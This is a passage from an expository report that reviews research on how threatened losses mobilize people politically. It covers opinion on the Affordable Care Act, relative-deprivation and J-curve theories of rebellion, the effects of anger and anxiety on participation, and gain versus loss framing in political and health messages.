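In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2023) surveyed the same people five times from 2010 to 2018, starting with 1,200 adults. On a nine-point scale, the predicted rating from strong Republicans rose from about 3 before 2018 to about 4 in 2018, while strong Democrats stayed near 6. Ratings from people with incomes under $35,000 rose about 0.65 points more than those from others. Strong Democrats said that health care mattered more to their vote than before, while strong Republicans said it mattered less. These answers are the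 closest the study comes to measuring mobilization.

Mettler and colleagues attribute the change to loss aversion and to salience (the threat made people notice the law). Their data cannot separate the two, and one result does not fit loss aversion well. Support rose most among people who said the law had not affected their own access to care, the group with the least to lose personally. By 2018 they rated it about as highly as did people it had helped a great deal. They may have noticed the law for the first time, or valued protection they might need later.

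The study's only measure of the threat is the year 2018, so it can't separate the threat's effect from that of anything else that changed after 2016. Mettler and colleagues found no comparable shift in opinion on Social Security spending or immigration, which makes a general change of mood less likely. But two more years of experience with the law could have had some effect, as could the change of president, since people who disliked the law because it was Barack Obama's had less reason to once he had left office. Thompson noted in Urban Milwaukee that "don't know" answers have almost vanished from the polls of KFF, a health policy research organization, so undecided people may account for some of the rise there. They cannot account for the rise in Gallup's polls, in which 4 percent had no opinion in both 2016 and 2017.

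Later polls don't clearly favor either explanation. Approval fell from 54 percent in 2020, Donald Trump's last full year in office, to 48 percent in 2021 under Joe Biden. That drop fits a receding threat, but it also fits a public that turns against whatever the president's party stands for. Yet approval was back at 55 percent in 2024, while Biden was still president, though Trump's election that year may have revived the threat.

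Americans faced another loss in 2025, when the larger insurance subsidies that Congress had introduced during the pandemic were due to expire. In a KFF poll that fall, 78 percent of adults, including 59 percent of Republicans, wanted Congress to extend them. By early November, as the parties fought over the issue during a government shutdown, Republican support had fallen to half (KFF, 2025). Those majorities suggest that a benefit can win wide protection within about four years, but many of the same people might also have supported creating it. Approval of the Affordable Care Act reached a record 57 percent in November, with a 10-point jump among independents, according to Gallup's *Independents Drive Approval of ACA to New High of 57%*. The subsidies expired anyway, and KFF reported that enrollment in 2026 fell for the first time in seven years. As the deadline approached, another KFF poll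 had found that most adults did not know the subsidies were about to end.

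## Rising expectations, relative deprivation and rebellion

Supporters of the Affordable Care Act defended a law that already existed. Several theories of revolution hold that people will also fight over something they had come to expect but never had. Most of these theories are older than prospect theory, but they apply the idea of an expectation-based reference point to whole societies.

### Tocqueville and the J-curve

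In *The Old Regime and the French Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville observed that the parts of France that had improved most before 1789 were the most discontented. He thought that people endure a hardship patiently while it seems inevitable but find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it, so a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform.

The political scientist James C. Davies read Karl Marx as expecting revolution when workers' misery grew relative to the living standards of the bourgeoisie. In his 1962 article *Toward a Theory of Revolution*, Davies argued that Marx had described half of the process, and that revolutions are most likely when a long period of economic and social improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal.

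Davies drew this as two lines over time. The upper line shows what people expect and keeps rising. The lower line shows what they get. It rises just below the upper line for years, then falls, forming an upside-down J. People tolerate the gap while it is small, but after the drop it becomes intolerable.

Davies's main cases were Dorr's Rebellion of 1842 (an armed attempt to widen the right to vote in Rhode Island), the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. The Russian curve lasted more than half a century and had smaller rises and falls, including a sharp drop when the government violently repressed protest in January 1905. It ended in the hardships of the First World War. Davies later applied the same curve to strikes, draft riots, student protests and the riots in black neighborhoods of American cities in the 1960s.

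### Gurr's three patterns

Ted Robert Gurr made the J-curve one case of a broader theory in his 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*. He defined relative deprivation as the gap between the conditions of life people think they are entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. The gap can open because people's means fall while their expectations stay the same (decremental deprivation), because their expectations rise while their means stay the same (aspirational deprivation), or because both rise together until the means fall (progressive deprivation, which is Davies's curve). Gurr thought that whether discontent turned violent also depended on whether people believed violence was justified and on how strong the government and its opponents were.

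The retiree's pension can illustrate how the three patterns differ from an ordinary loss. Suppose she received $1,000 a month last year and, in each case, now gets $100 less than she thinks she is due. In the progressive case, she has had $50 raises for years and expects another. The values come from the 1992 value function, which Gurr did not use.

| Pattern | Expects | Gets | Value, counted from expectation | Value, counted from last year |
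|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decremental | $1,000 | $900 | −129.5 | −129.5 |
| Aspirational | $1,100 | $1,000 | −129.5 | 0 |
| Progressive | $1,050 | $950 | −129.5 | −70.4 |

If expectations set the reference point, all three cases should anger her equally. If last year's pension sets it, the aspirational case is only a forgone gain. Evidence that people rebel over unmet hopes alone would therefore support the expectation account, while evidence that they rebel only after an actual decline would fit either account.

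### Personal and group deprivation

The term relative deprivation predates Gurr. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, trace it to Samuel Stouffer's surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Men in the Army Air Corps were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen, though they were promoted much faster. Stouffer reasoned that airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted. He inferred this comparison after seeing the results and never measured it.

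Smith and colleagues define relative deprivation as a judgment that one is worse off than some standard, accompanied by anger and resentment. Unlike prospect theory, this definition requires the person to think the shortfall undeserved. What people expect can differ from what they think is just. When a researcher asked employees of a manufacturing company to draw up one pay plan they expected and another they thought just, the two plans differed significantly.

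In 1966 the sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished egoistic deprivation, the feeling of being worse off than other individuals, from fraternal or group deprivation, the feeling that one's group is worse off than another. A retiree whose pension is smaller than her neighbor's may feel the egoistic kind and look for part-time work. If she thinks pensioners as a group have fallen unfairly behind workers, she has a reason to join a pensioners' march. People can feel either kind without the other, so a prosperous person may protest because their group is doing badly.

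### Collective violence in France

In a 1972 article, *Hardship and Collective Violence in France*, David Snyder and Charles Tilly tested the theories on France from 1830 to 1960. Yearly changes in prices and industrial production did little to explain the amount of collective violence, while government repression and national political activity explained more. Davies replied that a long series for a whole country, covering many kinds of disorder, was not an adequate test of a theory of revolution. Snyder and Tilly answered that Davies himself had applied his theory to conflicts of all sizes, including the Pullman railroad strike.

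They were right about that, but their national price and production figures cannot show whether the people who took part in the violence felt deprived. The French result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that hardship alone produces violence, but weaker evidence against the idea that felt injustice does.

### The J-curve and the American riots

Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977), in *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots*, came closer to testing what people felt. Davies had measured black Americans' satisfaction by dividing average family income by average years of schooling and comparing the result with the same figure for the whole population. His index rose from 57.5 percent in 1940 to a peak of 85.8 percent, then fell to around 75 percent. The timing of this fall implied unrest in the mid-1950s, about a decade before the riots. Davies explained the delay by arguing that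 it took later violence against black people in the South to turn the frustration into aggression.

Miller and colleagues rebuilt the index from national election surveys of individuals between 1956 and 1968, and the J-curve disappeared. In four of the seven surveys, black heads of household received slightly more income per year of schooling than white heads of household. Income per year of schooling is highest among people with little schooling, and black Americans were concentrated in that group, so the higher ratio did not mean that they were better off.

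The surveys also asked whether respondents' finances had improved over the past year and whether they expected them to improve. If the J-curve were right, the share of northern black respondents who reported improvement should have risen steadily until 1964 and then fallen continually. Reported and expected improvement should also have been positively correlated before 1964 and negatively correlated afterward. The table shows the answers from the North, where the riots were concentrated.

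| Year | Black: finances better | Black: expect better | Correlation between the two answers | White: finances better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 33% | 60% | .05 | 39% |
| 1958 | 21% | 68% | −.24 | 34% |
| 1960 | 46% | 54% | .71 | 36% |
| 1962 | 21% | 36% | .02 | 35% |
| 1964 | 44% | 72% | .34 | 48% |
| 1966 | 33% | 37% | .44 | 37% |
| 1968 | 32% | 27% | .51 | 34% |

All four predictions failed. Reported improvement fluctuated instead of climbing, and after 1964 it fell once and then leveled off. The link between past improvement and hope was erratic before 1964 and grew stronger afterward, and without a stable link there is no reason to think that a good decade makes people expect another. Hope also fell from 72 to 27 percent after 1964, whereas Davies predicted that expectations would stay high as conditions worsened.

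The surveys had between 52 and 184 northern black respondents each, so a single percentage could be off by 7 to 12 points. An error of that size is too small to explain a jump from 21 to 46 percent between 1958 and 1960. Miller and colleagues suggested that the instability itself might have led to the riots, since uncertainty about the future can be as frustrating as decline. They admitted that they could not connect the swings to the violence, and, like Davies, they offered their explanation after the event.

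### What surveys of individuals find

The meta-analysis by Smith and colleagues is the broadest test of relative deprivation. They found more than 860 studies and kept 210, with 293 separate samples and 186,073 respondents. They excluded most of the others because those studies had not asked people directly whether they felt deprived compared with someone or something. The excluded work included research in which Gurr inferred deprivation from trade, inflation, economic growth and news of crop failures.

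The average correlation between relative deprivation and its supposed effects was .11. With a correlation of that size, about 56 percent of the more deprived half of people would score above average on the outcome, compared with 44 percent of the less deprived half. The outcomes range from protest to prejudice, theft and poor health, so the figure does not measure the link with political action alone. The excluded studies that compared whole societies had an average correlation of .51, which suggests the theory can look much stronger when researchers infer feelings from national statistics.

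The link was significantly stronger under three conditions:

- **Feelings of injustice.** Researchers asked whether people were angry about a difference or thought it unfair, instead of only asking how large it was.
- **Matching levels.** Researchers paired group deprivation with group outcomes such as protest, and personal deprivation with personal ones such as taking a second job.
- **Better measurement.** Researchers used reliable scales made of several questions.

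These conditions explain some of the earlier failures, since many researchers had tried to predict protest from envy of other individuals. A follow-up, *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation* (2018), used 303 effect sizes from 31 countries and found that relative deprivation predicted outcomes more strongly in individualistic nations. Most theories of revolution do not account for such differences. A separate meta-analysis, *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (2008), supported a model in which group identification links collective action to a sense of injustice and to a belief that action will work.

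### Being poor and becoming poorer

*Economic grievances and political protest* (Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues, 2019) combined European survey data from 2006 to 2012 with newly collected data on protests in 28 countries. It found that existing economic disadvantage made people less likely to protest, while worsening prospects made them more politically active. Earlier researchers had often mixed these two kinds of deprivation, which helps explain why their results conflicted.

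A reference-point theory would predict this. People adapt to a low standard of living, which also leaves them with less time and money for politics, but a decline is a loss from what they are used to. Political context also mattered, because standing disadvantage did not keep people from taking part where many were already mobilized. *Economic Grievances, Political Grievances, and Protest* (Kriesi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that protest was especially strong when economic hardship and dissatisfaction with the political system rose together.

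However, evidence that decline mobilizes people does not show that losses mobilize them more than gains do. In a 1973 study of individuals that Miller and colleagues cite, Bernard Grofman and Edward Muller found that the potential for political violence was greatest among people who perceived either negative or positive change, and lowest among those who perceived no change. If change in either direction unsettles people, a decline may mobilize them for reasons that have little to do with loss aversion.

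Declines also need not be personal to matter politically. Dorn, Gstrein and Neumeier, in *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populist and Nationalist Movements*, conclude that the overall economy seems to matter more to voters than their own finances. That fits group deprivation better than egoistic deprivation, though voting for a populist party demands much less of people than protesting.

### Educated people without the careers they expected

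Education is one of the clearest ways to raise expectations, because students give up years of earnings for a career that may not exist when they graduate. After the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010, the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor compared individuals and countries and found more protest where rising education coincided with weak economic performance. In Gurr's terms, this is mostly aspirational deprivation, because many of these graduates had never held the jobs they felt they had earned.

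In Bangladesh, such a grievance quickly became mixed with others. In June 2024 a court restored a quota that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The government had abolished the quota in 2018 after earlier student protests, so applicants stood to lose the open competition they had enjoyed for six years. In July the Supreme Court cut the quota to 5 percent, which met most of the students' demand, but security forces had already killed many protesters. The movement turned against Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, who resigned and fled in August. Blocked careers help explain who marched first, but not why the protests grew after the court's concession.

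### Why the J-curve fits the past better than the future

Davies never specified how long the improvement must last, how far conditions must fall, or how to measure the gap that people find intolerable. Anyone who starts from a known revolt can therefore look backward for a suitable rise and fall. The analyst can also choose which event to treat as the breaking point. The Watts riot in Los Angeles took place in August 1965, but most of the riots occurred about two years later. If Watts is the breaking point, the relevant decline is the one from 1960 to 1962, and the analyst has to ignore the sharp recovery before the riot.

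The choice of years matters just as much. The surveys from 1956, 1964 and 1968 alone show the share of northern black respondents with improving finances rising from 33 to 44 percent, then falling to 32. The pattern disappears when the four surveys in between are included. Northern whites, who did not riot, had a similar rise and fall, from 35 percent in 1962 to 48 in 1964 and 34 in 1968.

A forecaster also has to count the J-curves that are not followed by revolution. The United States had a long boom and a severe collapse around 1929 without a revolution. Suppose, for illustration, that revolutions break out in 1 of every 200 country-years, that a J-curve precedes 80 percent of them, and that a similar rise and fall occurs in 10 percent of the years without one. In 10,000 country-years there would be 50 revolutions, 40 of them after a J-curve, and 995 J-curves with no revolution. A country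 that had just gone through a J-curve would have about a 4 percent chance of revolution, roughly eight times the usual risk, but a forecaster who predicted revolution every time would be wrong in about 96 cases out of 100.

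## Anger, anxiety and enthusiasm

Research on relative deprivation suggests that anger about a shortfall matters more than its size. If so, a heavy loss may lead to action only if it produces the right emotion. Researchers have two main theories about which emotion follows a loss and what people then do.

### Two theories of political emotion

Affective intelligence theory, which the political scientists George Marcus, W. Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in a 2000 book, holds that two emotional systems in the brain guide political behavior. According to the summary in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout* (Phillips and Plutzer, 2023), enthusiasm and anger activate a disposition system, which keeps people motivated to continue what they already do. Fear activates a surveillance system, which monitors the world for threats, interrupts routines and makes people look for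 information. On this view, anger may keep a regular voter voting, while fear may lead someone who never votes to reconsider.

Appraisal theory holds that a person's emotions depend on how she interprets an event. Suppose the retiree reads that the legislature has voted to cut her pension by $100 a month, and she thinks the vote was unfair and that pressure could reverse it. She will probably be angry, because she has someone to blame, the harm is certain and she feels some control over it. If she reads instead that the pension fund may run short in a few years, and nobody can say by how much or whose fault it is, she will probably be anxious. Loss aversion alone cannot explain the difference, because λ is the same in both cases.

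Affective intelligence theory and appraisal theories both imply that anger makes people more likely to act, but they differ on anxiety. Affective intelligence theory allows that anxious people may change their habits and take part, while appraisal theorists expect them to withdraw, especially when action is demanding.

Appraisal research also suggests that anger affects more than D, the satisfaction a person gets from taking part. According to research cited in Phoenix's *Anger (Mis)Management?*, angry people rely less on new information and play down risks. In *Emotion and Politics*, Webster and Albertson (2022) describe experiments after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which angry people were more optimistic about preventing another attack and fearful people less optimistic. In the calculus of voting, an angry person may therefore see a lower cost (C) and a better chance of success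 (P) than a frightened one.

### What anger adds to participation

In the best-known test, *Election night's alright for fighting* (2011), Valentino, Brader and colleagues asked participants to write about something in the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, depending on the group. They then asked about five acts: wearing a campaign button, volunteering for a campaign, attending a rally, talking to others and donating money. According to the University of Michigan's release, *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows* (2011), anger raised participation in each act by nearly a third, while anxiety and enthusiasm did not.

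Valentino and colleagues also found that anger was strongly related to participation in a national survey before the 2008 election, which asked respondents to rate how strongly they felt each of 12 emotions about the way things were going in the country. In pooled surveys from 1980 to 2004, they found that anger was associated with both easy acts, such as wearing a button, and more demanding ones, such as attending a rally or giving money. The association was stronger among people with more skills and resources. Political Science Now's *Feeling the 2020 Election* reports that enthusiasm leads to easy acts such as putting up a yard sign, and anxiety leads people to learn about politics.

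If threats bring anger and opportunities bring enthusiasm, then under this pattern losses would mobilize people more than gains when action takes real effort. But the experiment compared emotions, not a loss with an equal gain, and people can be angry about a promised benefit that never arrived. The experiment's five acts did not include voting, despite the title of the release.

In later experiments, described in *Emotions, campaigns, and political participation*, Weber (2013) found that anger at campaign messages increased people's intention to participate, and found a similar result in data on the advertisements campaigns ran. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Angry Politicians Make Angry Voters*, about 1,400 people read mock news stories about a political debate. Those who read about an enraged politician from their own party were more likely to feel angry themselves and to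 say they would attend rallies and vote.

*Why the Sky Didn't Fall* (Valentino and Neuner, 2017) applied the idea to threats to the right to vote. From 2002, 26 US states tightened their rules on registering and voting, and many Democrats said the laws would keep poor and black citizens from the polls. Yet most studies found little or no fall in turnout. Valentino and Neuner suspected that the laws made Democrats angry enough to offset the extra trouble of voting. A national survey and an experiment that varied how news stories described the laws supported this. All 750 survey respondents were white, so few belonged to the groups the laws were most likely to affect. Their anger fits the finding that people can be angry about an attack on their group even when they are not personally at risk, but the survey provides little evidence about how people who stood to lose their vote reacted.

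### What anxiety does instead

Anxious people look for information, but Webster and Albertson report that they focus on negative and threatening news and put more trust in experts who can offer protection from whatever worries them. In the experiments after September 11, fear also increased support for precautionary defense measures. An anxious retiree may therefore read more about pensions and trust an official who promises to keep the fund safe, without joining a campaign. Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues (2008), in *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?*, likewise expected political threats to lead people to search for information by making them anxious rather than angry.

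Learning can still have political consequences. When California voters considered Proposition 187, a 1994 measure against illegal immigrants, Latino immigrants in the state learned more about politics and attached more importance to racial issues.

Where dissent is dangerous, fear can discourage it. Lauren Young's *The Psychology of State Repression* (2019) reports an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. Young randomly assigned them to an exercise that induced mild fear or to a neutral one. The fearful group was much less willing to dissent, both in answers to hypothetical questions and in a measure of actual behavior. Fear also made participants more averse to risk and more pessimistic about the things people weigh before they dissent. Because all of them already supported the opposition, the experiment shows fear affecting mobilization itself. Fear may hold people back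 much less when the action is safe, such as phoning a representative in a democracy.

In January 2018, an emergency alert wrongly told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. Over the following days, Bergstrand and Robertson ran an online experiment with people in Hawaii and a control group on the US mainland (*Threat and Emotions*, 2020). Compared with the control group, the people in Hawaii who were most emotionally affected by the scare thought it more important to take part in activities to control nuclear weapons, protect the environment and address climate change.

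The last two causes had nothing to do with the missile, so a fright over one danger may make people care more about others. However, the most upset people may have been more worried about such dangers before the alert. Participants rated how important it was to act, which takes much less effort than acting.

### Who can turn anger into action

Efficacy, the belief that action can make a difference, helps explain why some people act on their anger. Political scientists distinguish internal efficacy, confidence in one's own ability to take part in politics, from external efficacy, the belief that the government will respond. Valentino, Gregorowicz and Groenendyk (2009), in *Efficacy, emotions and the habit of participation*, followed the same Americans from 1990 to 1992. Internal efficacy increased participation partly because confident people responded to policy threats with more anger. Fear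 did not produce this effect, and neither did external efficacy. The effect through anger appeared mainly among younger citizens, who were still forming the habit of taking part. Successful participation then raised internal efficacy, which left people better prepared to participate again.

People are more likely to join a collective effort when they think the group can succeed, although the collective action problem implies that they should then leave the work to others. *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* suggests that this is because people also have beliefs about whether their own participation adds anything, and that these beliefs separately predict action. If so, organizers should tell people what their own participation will add, as well as that the campaign will win. Efficacy also remains central to the social identity model of collective action, which Lucarini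 (2025), in *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, describes as a foundational framework.

Groups that have long been ignored may have less reason to believe that action works. In *The Anger Gap* (2019), the political scientist Davin Phoenix argued that African Americans express less anger about politics than white Americans and are less likely to turn it into participation. He attributed this partly to stereotypes about black anger and partly to resignation after a long history of injustice. In his account, many black Americans see a new policy threat as normal, while white Americans see it as a departure from the norm. In prospect theory's terms, the same policy would be a loss for white Americans but close to the reference point for many black Americans.

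Phoenix's experiment in the Detroit area in 2013 and 2014 allows a partial test. He showed 148 black and 139 white adults a flyer about a real proposal to privatize the city's water department. The threat version warned of job cuts, lower water quality and higher rates. Participants then rated their emotions and could add their names to a letter to the state legislature, which is closer to real political action than what most experiments measure.

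The threat made both groups angry, and black participants slightly more so. This counts against the idea that they did not feel the change as a loss. The difference Phoenix reports came at the next step, in the link between anger and signing the letter:

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Link between anger and signing | 0.46 (standard error 0.34) | 0.69 (standard error 0.33) |
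| After allowing for efficacy and other political attitudes | 0.74 (0.38) | 0.61 (0.31) |

Phoenix's experiment is weak evidence for a racial gap. He emphasizes that the first figure was statistically significant for white participants but not for black participants, but the gap between 0.46 and 0.69 is about half its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap disappears once the model includes efficacy, which fits Phoenix's explanation. However, his black participants reported more political trust and efficacy than his white ones, and he did not measure resignation.

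Other evidence suggests that anger may lead black Americans to different kinds of action. Webster and Albertson describe experiments in which anger about race led black participants to give more money to black organizations such as the NAACP. Phoenix himself notes that black Americans made up only 1.6 percent of the Occupy protesters against economic inequality in 2011, but that threats to black lives drew many into the Black Lives Matter protests. Black Americans were also the only one of four large racial and ethnic groups whose turnout rose between the 2006 and 2010 midterms.

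### From feeling to ballot

Most of these studies depend on what people say they have done or would do. Phillips and Plutzer checked such answers against official records of who voted. They used four surveys of 1,000 Americans each, taken between 3 and 15 months before the 2018 midterm elections. The surveys asked people what made them proud and angry, what made them hopeful and worried about the next 12 months, and how strongly they felt each emotion. Phillips and Plutzer then matched 2,393 respondents to voter files and accounted for whether each had voted in 2016, since people who vote in one election tend to vote in the next.

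Worry was the only emotion with a statistically significant effect. Moving from no worry to extreme worry roughly doubled the odds of voting. The same move multiplied the odds by about 1.6 for anger and 1.5 for enthusiasm, but chance could explain both results. The three effects did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that worry mobilizes people more than anger does. It does weaken the claim that anger is especially effective at getting people to vote. Worry was also the better measure of threat as this report defines it, because the worry question asked about the future and the anger question about the present.

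False claims of having voted may explain why earlier researchers found larger effects. Among 276 people who had not voted according to the records, those who felt more anger or enthusiasm were more likely to say they had. Of those who had also not voted in 2016, the predicted share who made this false claim rose from 23 percent at a middling level of anger to 36 percent at the highest, and from 31 to 55 percent for enthusiasm. When Phillips and Plutzer used people's own reports instead of the records, the estimated effects of anger and enthusiasm on turnout were two to three times as large. The survey evidence in Valentino and colleagues also relies on people's own reports, so it probably overstates the effect of anger somewhat.

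The source of people's anger also seemed to matter. Half the respondents named something in American politics that made them proud or angry, and the other half named something in the news. The table shows the predicted chance of voting in 2018 as each emotion rises from a moderate level to its maximum.

| Question asked about | Emotion | Did not vote in 2016 | Voted in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Anger | 12% to 19% | 81% to 88% |
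| Politics | Worry | 12% to 19% | 81% to 88% |
| Politics | Enthusiasm | 16% to 19% | 85% to 88% |
| The news | Anger | 24% to 25% | 90% to 90% |
| The news | Worry | 22% to 26% | 89% to 91% |
| The news | Enthusiasm | 25% to 30% | 89% to 91% |

Anger about politics was associated with a rise of 7 points, and anger about the news with almost none. A retiree furious at the legislature has more reason to vote than before, whereas one furious about a crime report may not. But the difference between the two versions of the question was not statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

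Another weakness of the experiments is that researchers usually measure an emotion's effect within minutes of inducing it, while a voter may have to wait months to act on it. Carey Stapleton, who studied the angry politicians, called anger a short-term emotion. If he is right, anger should increase petition signing and donations, which people can do at once, more than voting in a distant election. Phillips and Plutzer did find effects up to 15 months later, but they measured emotions that people already had about politics, which may last longer than a mood that a writing task creates.

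Angry material does not always have the intended effect, either. Chapman (2022), in *Rage donations and mobilization*, cites a study of Twitter activity around Black Lives Matter in which images in general helped draw people into the campaign, but images that evoked anger did not. *Angry losers* found that reminding people of real elections their side had lost had no effect on anti-democratic attitudes, though attitudes are not the same as action. Chapman adds that very little research shows whether campaigns can evoke anger at all, and field tests of threatening appeals are the best way to find out.

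## Gain and loss framing in political and health persuasion

Most campaigns can only describe a choice as a possible loss, because they cannot take anything away from the people they write to. Health researchers have run many of the tests of whether this wording changes minds, because doctors and public agencies also want to know whether to warn people or encourage them.

### Three kinds of frame

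Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing experiments into three kinds, which helped explain why the experiments' results seemed to conflict.

| Kind of frame | What the wording describes | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | The outcomes of a sure option and a gamble | 200 of 600 people will be saved | 400 of 600 people will die |
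| Attribute | One feature of a thing | Beef that is 75% lean | Beef that is 25% fat |
| Goal | The results of acting or not acting | If you call, you can keep your benefit | If you do not call, you can lose your benefit |

The risky-choice example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving them all. People tend to prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a larger framing effect than usual. But according to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, the effect can grow, disappear or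 reverse depending on whether the options mention only the people saved, only those not saved, or both.

An attribute frame changes how people rate a thing. For example, people rate beef higher when it is labeled by its lean percentage than when the same beef is labeled by its fat percentage. Quattrone and Tversky used this kind of frame when they compared unemployment and employment rates.

Goal frames most resemble campaign material. Both versions of a goal frame recommend the same act and differ only in whether they describe the benefit of doing it or the loss from not doing it. The letter telling the retiree she will "lose" $100 a month unless she calls her representative is a goal frame, so a strong effect in the disease problem is weak evidence that the letter will work.

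### Arguments about policy

Political arguments rarely come in such closely matched pairs. Jerit (2009) quotes both sides of the debate over adding private accounts to Social Security, the US public pension. Senator Charles Schumer said in 2005 that people would lose money under the plan unless their accounts earned an amazingly high return. The vice president told young workers to expect a far higher return than the existing system could pay. As in this debate, opponents of a change usually predict losses and supporters predict gains, so it is hard to tell whether an audience responds to the loss or to the case against change.

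The same difficulty affects *Changing minds* (Cobb and Kuklinski, 1997), which tested arguments for and against the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and health care reform. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were easy or hard to understand, and measured participants' opinions at three points in time. The arguments against both proposals worked especially well. Hard arguments were the most effective against NAFTA and easy ones against health care reform, so simplicity does not explain the advantage. Participants may have feared losing what they had, but they may also have distrusted change or doubted that the proposals would work.

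To separate these explanations, a researcher has to write loss arguments for both sides. A supporter of private accounts, for example, could warn young workers that they will lose years of investment returns without them. In two experiments reported in *Cognitive Biases and the Strength of Political Arguments*, Arceneaux (2012) found that arguments that evoke loss aversion through fear were more persuasive, even when people also heard a counterargument. He later wrote in *How Human Evolution Shapes our Response to Politics* (2014) that the loss-framed argument beat the gain-framed one whichever position it supported. It was especially persuasive to participants he had primed to feel anxious, so he does not expect loss arguments to win every debate. He attributes the bias to evolution, a claim that experiments on persuasion cannot test.

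Experiments on support for free trade give a better idea of how large such effects are and how long they last. The online appendix to *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* covers two, one with a survey panel and one with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The table shows how much each frame changed support, in the study's own units, with standard errors of 0.02 or 0.03.

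| Frame | Panel, at first | Panel, later | Mechanical Turk, at first | Mechanical Turk, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Negative | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Both together | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

The positive frame did not raise support for trade, and it did almost nothing to offset the negative frame when people read both. This resembles Arceneaux's result with counterarguments. But most of the negative frame's effect had faded by the panel's later survey, and more than half had faded among the Mechanical Turk workers. The positive frame may also have failed for a reason unrelated to loss aversion, such as people having already heard the case for trade.

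Negative descriptions of a candidate seem to have longer-lasting effects than positive ones. In a preregistered experiment, people's preferences changed less when a positive description followed a negative one than when the order was reversed, even if they knew the candidate's party.

Researchers have also described the same facts about a range of social problems in either negative or positive terms. The negative descriptions upset people more and made them judge the problems more serious and more deserving of government attention. But people supported a remedy equally whether researchers described it as reducing bad outcomes or increasing good ones. Describing a problem as a loss can therefore raise concern without increasing support for any particular solution.

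### Screening and prevention

Health researchers have a more specific theory of when loss frames should work. In *Shaping perceptions to motivate healthy behavior*, Rothman and Salovey (1997) observed that people generally thought loss frames were effective, although experimental results were inconsistent. They argued that a loss frame's effect depends on the kind of decision.

Their hypothesis distinguishes detection from prevention. A mammogram feels risky because it may reveal a cancer. Prospect theory holds that people take risks to avoid losses, so a loss frame should make them more willing to have a mammogram. Sunscreen feels safe because it is meant to keep a healthy person healthy. People avoid risks when they think about gains, so a gain frame should work better for sunscreen. The hypothesis relies on how people treat risk and does not require loss aversion (λ above 1). If loss aversion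 alone were at work, loss frames should work better for both.

Some early results favored loss framing. In 1987 Meyerowitz and Chaiken found that young women had more favorable attitudes toward breast self-examination, and stronger intentions to do it, after reading a brochure about the costs of not doing it than after reading one about the benefits of doing it. Later experiments on screening gave mixed results.

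O'Keefe and Jensen's 2007 meta-analysis of 93 disease prevention studies, with 21,656 participants, found that gain frames were more persuasive, but the difference corresponded to a correlation of only .03. If half of all readers accepted the advice, that would mean about 51.5 percent of gain-frame readers and 48.5 percent of loss-frame readers did so. Even this small advantage seemed to come from messages about dental hygiene. There was no significant difference for safer sex, skin cancer prevention or diet, although the analysis had enough data to detect fairly small effects. Their 2009 meta-analysis of 53 disease detection studies found a similarly slight advantage for loss frames, mainly in messages about breast cancer.

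Both results were in the direction Rothman and Salovey had predicted, but they were too small to be much use to anyone writing a leaflet. Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007), in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*, replied that newer approaches to framing were promising. Looking for the audiences and conditions that make a frame work is reasonable, but each new condition tested raises the chance of finding an effect by luck.

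Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, suspected that earlier reviews had hidden an effect by mixing different outcomes. They analyzed 189 effect sizes from 94 studies, separating behavior from attitudes and intentions. Gain frames encouraged preventive behavior more than loss frames did, with a correlation of .083. On the same assumption as before, about 54 percent of people would act after a gain message and 46 percent after a loss message. That difference would be worthwhile for a cheap leaflet sent to millions. They found no effect of framing on attitudes or intentions. They also found none in studies of detection, so that half of the original hypothesis was not supported.

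There are reasons to treat the .083 correlation cautiously. It is odd for a message to change what people do without changing their attitudes or intentions, since persuasion is supposed to work through these. Gallagher and Updegraff found the effect mainly for skin cancer prevention, smoking and physical activity, whereas O'Keefe and Jensen had found no significant difference for skin cancer prevention. The behavior measure also combined self-reported and observed behavior. Gallagher and Updegraff justified this by noting that the two usually correlate above .50 in these areas, but people could still overstate their good habits considerably with a correlation of that size. The correlation between framing and preventive behavior was .150 in the 6 studies that measured behavior immediately and .077 in the 26 that measured it later, although this difference was significant in only one of their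 two analyses.

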